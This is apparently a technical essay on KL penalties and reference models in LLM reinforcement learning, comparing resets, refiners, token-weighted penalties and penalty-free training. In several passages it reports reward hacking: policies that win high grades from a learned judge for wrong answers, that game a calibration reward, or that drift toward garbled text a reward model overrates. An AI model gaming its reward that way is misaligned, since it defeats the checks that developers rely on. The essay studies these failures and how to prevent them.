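*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists both the pretrained model and the SFT model as usual choices of reference. The choice matters most for features of an answer that don't affect the reward. Suppose the SFT model opens 60% of its answers with "Here are", the pretrained model opens 1% that way, and the opening has no effect on the reward. The optimal policy then opens 60% of its answers that way if the reference is the SFT model, and 1% if it is the pretrained model.

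With a pretrained reference, the policy would also inherit the pretrained model's other behaviors that the reward doesn't measure. A reward model will easily detect that an answer about a president runs on into internet gambling law, but it may miss a popular myth or a detail that was never in the article. OpenAI's labelers found invented material in far more of GPT-3's closed-domain responses than of the SFT model's, so the penalty would work against SFT's reduction in invented material.

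The benefit for questions answered from memory is doubtful, because a pretrained model hasn't learned to decline them either. *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that staying closer to the pretrained reference improves calibration, and proves a version of this for overconfident policies that reinforcement learning has moved far from that reference. But a model with calibrated probabilities can still make false assertions, as the example of the twenty towns showed.

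Another option is to use several references at once. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) argues that a single reference biases training toward its own quirks, and gives the exact optimum when each reference ρᵢ has a weight αᵢ and the weights sum to 1. The combined penalty is then β times

Σ π(y) · [ ln π(y) − Σ αᵢ · ln ρᵢ(y) ]

This penalty equals, up to a constant, the KL divergence from a single policy whose probabilities are proportional to the weighted geometric mean of the references' probabilities. The earlier formula for the optimal policy therefore still applies, with this combined policy as the reference. The combined policy's log-odds between two responses are the weighted average of the references' log-odds.

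If we treat the opening as such a choice, equal weights on the SFT model (60%) and the pretrained model (1%) give a combined rate of 11%. An earlier approximation by Le and colleagues, which uses a harmonic mean, would give 3%. With three equally weighted SFT models, only one of which has the habit, the exact rate is 5%. Mixing therefore weakens a habit that only one model has, but does not weaken one that all the references share.

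The geometric mean also tends to make a response rare if any one reference rarely gives it. If one model declines unfamiliar questions 30% of the time and another declines once in 10,000, the equal mixture declines only 0.6% of the time. Adding an ordinary SFT model to a well-behaved reference can therefore undo most of the benefit of that reference. The analysis is purely theoretical, and it doesn't measure how a mixture affects false assertions or style.

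### Resetting the reference

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, study reference resets, in which training periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. Suppose each round of training finds the exact optimum for its reference. Starting from the policy π₀, the first two rounds give

π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( 2r(y)/β )

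where ∝ means "is proportional to". After t rounds the exponent is t · r(y)/β, so each round shifts the log-odds by the same amount, the reward gap divided by β.

Suppose an SFT model answers unfamiliar questions 98% of the time, β is 0.1, and the reward model scores declining 0.05 higher than answering. Each round then lowers the log-odds of answering by 0.5.

| Completed rounds | Share of questions answered |
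|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 97% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 8 | 47% |
| 12 | 11% |
| 16 | 2% |

Training would stop at 97% with a fixed reference. When the reference is reset each round, the penalty depends only on the divergence from the latest reference. These divergences add up to 0.24 nats over the 16 steps, whereas a fixed reference would give a divergence of 3.8 nats at the end.

The final policy is the same as the optimum for the original reference with β sixteen times smaller. Resets therefore need another justification, and Huang, Jiang and colleagues find one in how training reaches that policy. Ordinary policy-gradient training changes each response's logit in proportion to its current probability, so a common response that scores fairly well can take probability from a rarer one that scores better.

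Suppose a policy invents a birthplace 10% of the time (reward 0), makes a hedged guess 82% of the time (reward 0.8) and declines to answer 8% of the time (reward 1). A small gradient step on the three logits raises the average reward but makes the policy decline less often, even though declining has the highest reward. But in an exact round, the best response always gains the most.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that this crowding out can be severe. In their one-prompt example, the starting model gives a best response at least about a sixth of the time. Policy-gradient training, even with exact gradients, makes such responses exponentially rare before their probability recovers. A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent this. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to end up near the maximum reward, and a weak penalty counteracts the drop only after most of it has happened.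 Resets allow a strong penalty in every round, which keeps each step small and reliable.

Their guarantee depends on how often the starting model already gives a best response. If each round is solved exactly, their bound on the number of rounds is only about 2.4 times as large for a model that declines once in 10,000 times as for one that declines 2% of the time. But each round must also be more accurate, and the bound on total gradient steps grows about 200-fold. Even with resets, the model still has to sample the better behavior. The bounds on gradient steps also assume a simplified model with fixed features and a reward linear in those features.

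Resets also allow damage as well as repairs, so choosing the number of rounds is much like choosing β. In the earlier example, the reward model overrates garbled text by 0.6, and the garbled text starts with log-odds of −20 against normal text. At β = 0.1, it becomes more common than normal text in the fourth round. If declining scores 0.2 higher than answering, the policy declines more than half the time after two rounds, so developers can stop before the garbled text takes over. If declining scores only 0.1 higher, that takes four rounds, and the garbled text becomes more common than normal text in the same round.

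If the reward ignores a habit of style, rounds of exact optimization don't change how often it appears. Real training can make the habit more common by accident, as in the earlier "Here are" calculation. A penalty with a fixed reference would pull the rate back toward its original level, but after a reset the penalty pulls toward the higher rate instead.

Practitioners disagree about the risk. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from failed training runs, describes runs in which reward rises steadily and divergence from the reference keeps growing while performance on held-out tests falls, typically over steps 100 to 300. It recommends keeping the reference fixed and either raising β or stopping earlier, and considers resetting the reference about every 100 steps safe only when the algorithm was designed for a moving reference.

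By contrast, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that resets improved the summarization of Reddit posts and kept the policy where the reward model was more accurate. A more accurate reward model should help against any flaw it can recognize, but this experiment didn't count false claims.

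### Corrected responses in place of a fixed reference

An SFT model can sometimes recognize an error that it would make itself. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to replace the KL penalty. After the policy answers a prompt, the frozen reference model receives both the prompt and the answer. It is instructed to repeat a good answer word for word and otherwise to make the smallest correction that fixes it. If the corrected version gets a higher reward than the original, the policy is also trained to imitate it; otherwise, the correction is discarded.

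An acceptable answer therefore incurs almost no penalty, however unlikely the SFT model would have been to write it. A policy that stopped using a stock opening would incur no penalty for the change unless the refiner put the opening back and that version received a higher reward.

Ma and colleagues first trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on general conversation and on programming problems. With a KL penalty, the reward and the divergence from the reference both leveled off early. Without a constraint, the policy improved and then collapsed into poor output. With the refiner, both reward and divergence kept rising. However, they had deliberately chosen a learning rate at which training with the default KL penalty began to collapse, then tuned β to stabilize training. That choice favors a method meant for large departures from the reference.

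A second comparison used a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model, tested on four sets of programming problems. The starting model solved an average of 25.2%. Training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raised this to 29.3%, and adding the refiner raised it to 33.0%. The refiner also increased training time from 17.8 to 26.3 hours. Late in the run, it improved fewer than one response in ten, so most of the extra computation produced nothing to learn from.

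The paper doesn't report a rate of false assertions, but a few of its examples are informative. In one, both the policy and the reference model answered "The tortoise" when asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life. The refiner changed the answer to the hare, correcting an inherited error. A KL penalty would have discouraged this correction.

In two other examples, the refiner kept questionable claims. The policy generated the claim that a kind of honey mushroom "has been found in space debris", which appears to be made up. The refiner repeated it, and Ma and colleagues present the answer as accurate. In an answer about the Oxford dictionary, the refiner removed a sentence fragment but kept the claim that the dictionary began as a supplement to the *Oxford English Dictionary*.

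The refiner has the same stored facts as the reference model. It can correct a myth if the truth is also among those facts, or a bug if the reward shows that the program failed. It can't look up the chemist's birthplace. It could still replace a guess with "I don't know" if instructed to, but the correction would matter only if the reward model scored it higher than the guess.

### Charging less for chosen changes

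A penalty that was low for changes in confidence and high for all other changes could work where no single β does. One such case is the garbled-text example when declining scores only 0.1 higher than answering. Suppose the choice between answering and declining has a β of 0.02, and every later token has a β of 0.1. The policy then answers 25% of unfamiliar questions instead of 98%, and the garbled text stays at about one in a million.

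*Se-DPO* (2026) gives each token its own β within DPO. A smaller β at a position lets the policy depart further from the reference there. This is easy to write down, but the paper calls how to set the values the central question. A program can't simply look up which token expresses unjustified confidence. Unjustified confidence may appear in the first word of a reply, in a "probably" halfway through, or in a detail that the model should have left out.

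The penalty's effect also depends on how it is computed. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the gradient of the divergence for a whole response penalizes each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it, whereas a token-level version penalizes it only for its own. Under the whole-response version, a low β on "I" in "I don't know" would still leave that token penalized if the rest of the refusal also differed from the reference.

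Even a uniform penalty may only weakly discourage changes to single decisions. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) divides a model's reasoning into stretches of typically 100 to 500 tokens and single tokens that determine whether the model stops or tries again. If all tokens drift by similar amounts, the long stretches incur a penalty about a hundred times larger than the decisions do. Declining a question could likewise incur a smaller penalty than rewriting an answer, if the model can already phrase a refusal.

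Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, tested a penalty that varies with the reference model's certainty. At each position they compute

certainty = (maximum entropy − entropy) / maximum entropy

The reference model's certainty is calculated from its entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Certainty is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one token and 0 when all tokens are equally likely. The method raises certainty to a chosen power and multiplies the KL penalty by the result.

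They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch to add numbers of up to seven digits in written steps, then used reinforcement learning to train it on eight digits. Most mistakes came at a few "critical tokens", where the model had to handle the extra digit and was less certain than usual. The probability of the right token often fell back to its initial level with the standard penalty, but it rose and stayed high with the weighted penalty, and the model learned the longer sums much better.

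This method weakens the penalty where the reference is uncertain, but an SFT model that makes false assertions often gives a high probability to answering. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the certainty is 0.99 at a position where the reference chooses an answer over a refusal 98% of the time, and 0.72 where it spreads its probability evenly over twenty towns. Raised to the tenth power, these become 0.91 and 0.04. The penalty would almost vanish for the choice of town but barely change for the decision to answer, which is the behavior that training needs to change. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty doesn't address overconfidence.

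Later work on reasoning applies the same principle more crudely. In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce Archer, which ranks the tokens within each response by entropy. They set β to zero for the top 20%, mostly words that steer the reasoning, and to 0.001 for the rest, because they associate low entropy with factual knowledge worth keeping. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also concentrates the penalty on low-entropy tokens.

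With Qwen3 4B, Archer averaged 67.1% accuracy on six sets of math problems, compared with 61.6% for GRPO without a penalty, although Archer also changed the limits on each update. Its assumption is risky for the flaws that SFT leaves behind, because the penalty stays in force on any flaw with low entropy. A stock phrase has low entropy because the model repeats it so reliably, and a false answer can have low entropy because the model has learned a myth.

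*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to targeting a specific flaw, wordiness. Its method first marks which tokens are essential to the reasoning. If a response exceeds a length limit, the method drops the KL penalty on the redundant tokens and adds a new penalty that makes them less likely. Essential tokens keep the usual KL penalty. The same design could work on a list of stock phrases, but the study of "not X, but Y" showed that the same words can be useful in one sentence and empty in another.

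A penalty can also distinguish between changes by their reward. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) weakens the pull toward the reference on low-reward samples and strengthens it on high-reward ones. This would let a model move away from responses already known to be bad while limiting how far it could move toward suspiciously high scores. The experiments are on image generation. In a language model, the method would help with invented facts only if the reward model already gave them low scores.

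Developers can also restrict which tokens the reward changes, instead of adjusting the penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which trains models to reason about their own uncertainty, tested this with a reward for calibration. When the reward applied to the whole response, accuracy fell to zero, presumably because a model can earn the full reward by answering wrongly and reporting no confidence. A KL penalty might have slowed this but would not have removed the incentive. When the reward applied only to the analysis and the stated confidence, accuracy was 62.0% on one evaluation, but calibration was still weaker than with the paper's main method, which rewards correctness and calibration together.

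This approach comes closest to letting a model correct its confidence while protecting its other abilities. But it requires the model to state its confidence in a fixed place, which most chat responses don't have.

### Training without a penalty

With any positive β, the optimal policy keeps some probability on every response the reference can produce, including bad ones. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that near this optimum, making bad outputs rarer lowers the penalized reward. Setting β to zero removes that trade-off.

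Many recipes for training reasoning models now omit the KL penalty. Liu, Wang and colleagues list DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork-OR1 among the 2025 methods whose developers argue for removing it, and Ackermann and colleagues add GLM-4.5 and Olmo. These recipes use rules to check the result, for example by comparing a final answer with the correct one. Such rules stay accurate when the policy starts writing in an unfamiliar way, whereas a learned reward model may become less accurate because its training comparisons came from models close to the starting policy.

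Some developers keep the penalty even for checkable tasks. DeepSeek-R1's training used a β of 0.001 and periodically reset the reference model. ProRL, a method for long training runs, also keeps a penalty and resets the reference. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that ProRL's developers argue that dropping the penalty mostly suits pretrained models that have not had extensive SFT. If so, the penalty is hardest to drop for the models most likely to have inherited flaws from SFT.

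An ablation of Archer is consistent with this. The starting model had learned its reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the researchers varied only the KL penalty's weight, β, on low-entropy tokens. The model solved 29.4% of a set of programming problems at β = 0.001, but 26.6% at zero and 26.2% at 0.005. Without the penalty, its output also became more repetitive.

The risk is greater when the judge is a learned model. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on grade-school mathematics and used a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge. Although the judge could see the correct answer, the policy learned to get high grades for wrong answers, and its true accuracy collapsed. As this happened, the size of the reward gradient rose sharply.

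They therefore propose penalizing the size of the gradient instead of the distance from a reference. They argue that exploitable errors in a reward often form sharp peaks, where a small change in the response produces a large change in score, and that a large gradient is a sign of such a peak. The gradient penalty prevented the model from exploiting the judge, and it did better than a KL penalty in their experiments with reward models.

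The method has no reference policy, so it doesn't penalize the model for dropping a stock phrase or a false assertion inherited from the SFT model. But Ackermann and colleagues say that their theory doesn't rule out regions where the reward is consistently wrong. If raters generally prefer a confident answer to "I don't know", the reward has no sharp peak for the method to avoid, and the model will learn to answer confidently.

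Dropping the penalty also doesn't reward the model for changing. Olmo 3's RL stage had no penalty, yet it restored little of the variety lost in earlier training.

### What a penalty fails to stabilize

Giving up the penalty would matter less if it did little to stabilize training. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ARMOR* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was about to decline. They then continued training from this best checkpoint with different values of β, using the same checkpoint as the reference. The reward was the correctness of the answer, so errors in a reward model can't explain the results.

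Without a penalty, the test score fell while the training reward kept rising. Setting β to 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 only delayed the decline. With β at 1, the score was stable but stopped improving. Using the original pretrained model as the reference made performance deteriorate rapidly, which is further evidence against that remedy.

Huang, Wu and colleagues trace the failure partly to the direction of the divergence. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ ρ), stays small when the policy drops most of the reference's responses, as long as those it keeps are fairly common in the reference. A policy can therefore rely on a few shortcuts that work on the training problems. In their runs, raising β greatly reduced KL(π ‖ ρ) but had much less effect on KL(ρ ‖ π), which is large when the policy drops responses that are common in the reference.

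Penalizing KL(ρ ‖ π) directly would stop the policy from dropping those responses, but some of them are flaws. The multiple-reference analysis also gives the optimal policy for this penalty:

π*(y) = β · ρ(y) / ( c − r(y) )

where c is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the SFT model answers 98% of unfamiliar questions, declining scores 0.2 higher and β is 0.02, the optimal policy still answers 10% of them. Under the usual penalty it answers 0.2%. As Che and colleagues show, the reversed divergence sets a floor under the answer rate that is roughly proportional to β. That would prevent a slide into refusing everything, but the floor also applies to questions that the model should decline.

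ARMOR replaces the penalty with examples. For each training problem, it adds one correct response from the reference model to the group of the policy's own responses. It also adjusts the update rule to treat the group as coming from a mixture of the two models. In the experiments, ARMOR's test scores kept improving where DAPO's declined.

The added responses preserve useful ways of solving problems, and they don't reinforce wrong final answers because a filter removes incorrect responses. But the filter checks only correctness, so if 60% of the reference's correct solutions begin with "Here are", 60% of the added examples do too, and the policy receives a reward for imitating them.

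### Repairing the demonstrations first

All of these methods compensate for a flaw the model has already learned. If developers repair the demonstrations before SFT, both the initialization and the reference improve, and developers can keep the usual penalty. The strictest version of knowledge-aligned SFT cut unsupported claims in biographies by more than three quarters, although the model also declined to write half of the biographies.

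Suppose the anchor model declines half of all unfamiliar questions instead of 2%. With the 2% anchor and β = 0.02, the reward model had to score declining 0.078 higher than answering for the optimal policy to decline half the time. With the new anchor, the optimal policy declines that often even when the two score the same. Refusals are also easier to reinforce in training, because a group of eight responses to one question contains at least one refusal 99.6% of the time, up from 15%.

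The case for repairing style is even stronger, because rewards often don't depend on style, and the optimal policy then keeps the reference model's style. If editors vary the openings of the demonstrations until "Here are" begins 5% of the SFT model's answers, the penalty helps to hold it at 5%. Editors can do this without measuring what the model knows, but it won't fix every habit. "Serendipity" became OLMo's favorite word after SFT even though it was rare in the demonstrations, so deleting the examples that contained it might not have been enough.

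One recent result is evidence against repairing the model before reinforcement learning. *CalibraRL* (2026) trains models to answer questions from retrieved documents, with a reward that penalizes misplaced confidence and allows abstention. Applying this training directly to Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct gave better results than fine-tuning them first with R-Tuning, an SFT method that teaches a model to recognize questions beyond its knowledge.

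Both models had already been through full post-training, so the comparison was between correcting finished chat models once and correcting them twice. It doesn't show what would have happened if their original demonstrations had contained only facts the models knew. Models given retrieved documents also depend less on remembered facts, which is where ordinary demonstrations go wrong. Still, the result suggests that an extra round of SFT can do more harm than good, even when it is meant to teach abstention.

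Repaired demonstrations can also teach a model to decline questions it could answer. The penalty then preserves that fault, but it is fairly easy to correct. If the model declines half of the questions it knows and a correct answer scores just 0.1 higher than declining, the optimal policy at β = 0.02 answers 99% of them. Training also has plenty of examples of both behaviors, because both are common from the start. The reward would have less influence if the reference almost always answered, since the reference would then largely determine what the model does.
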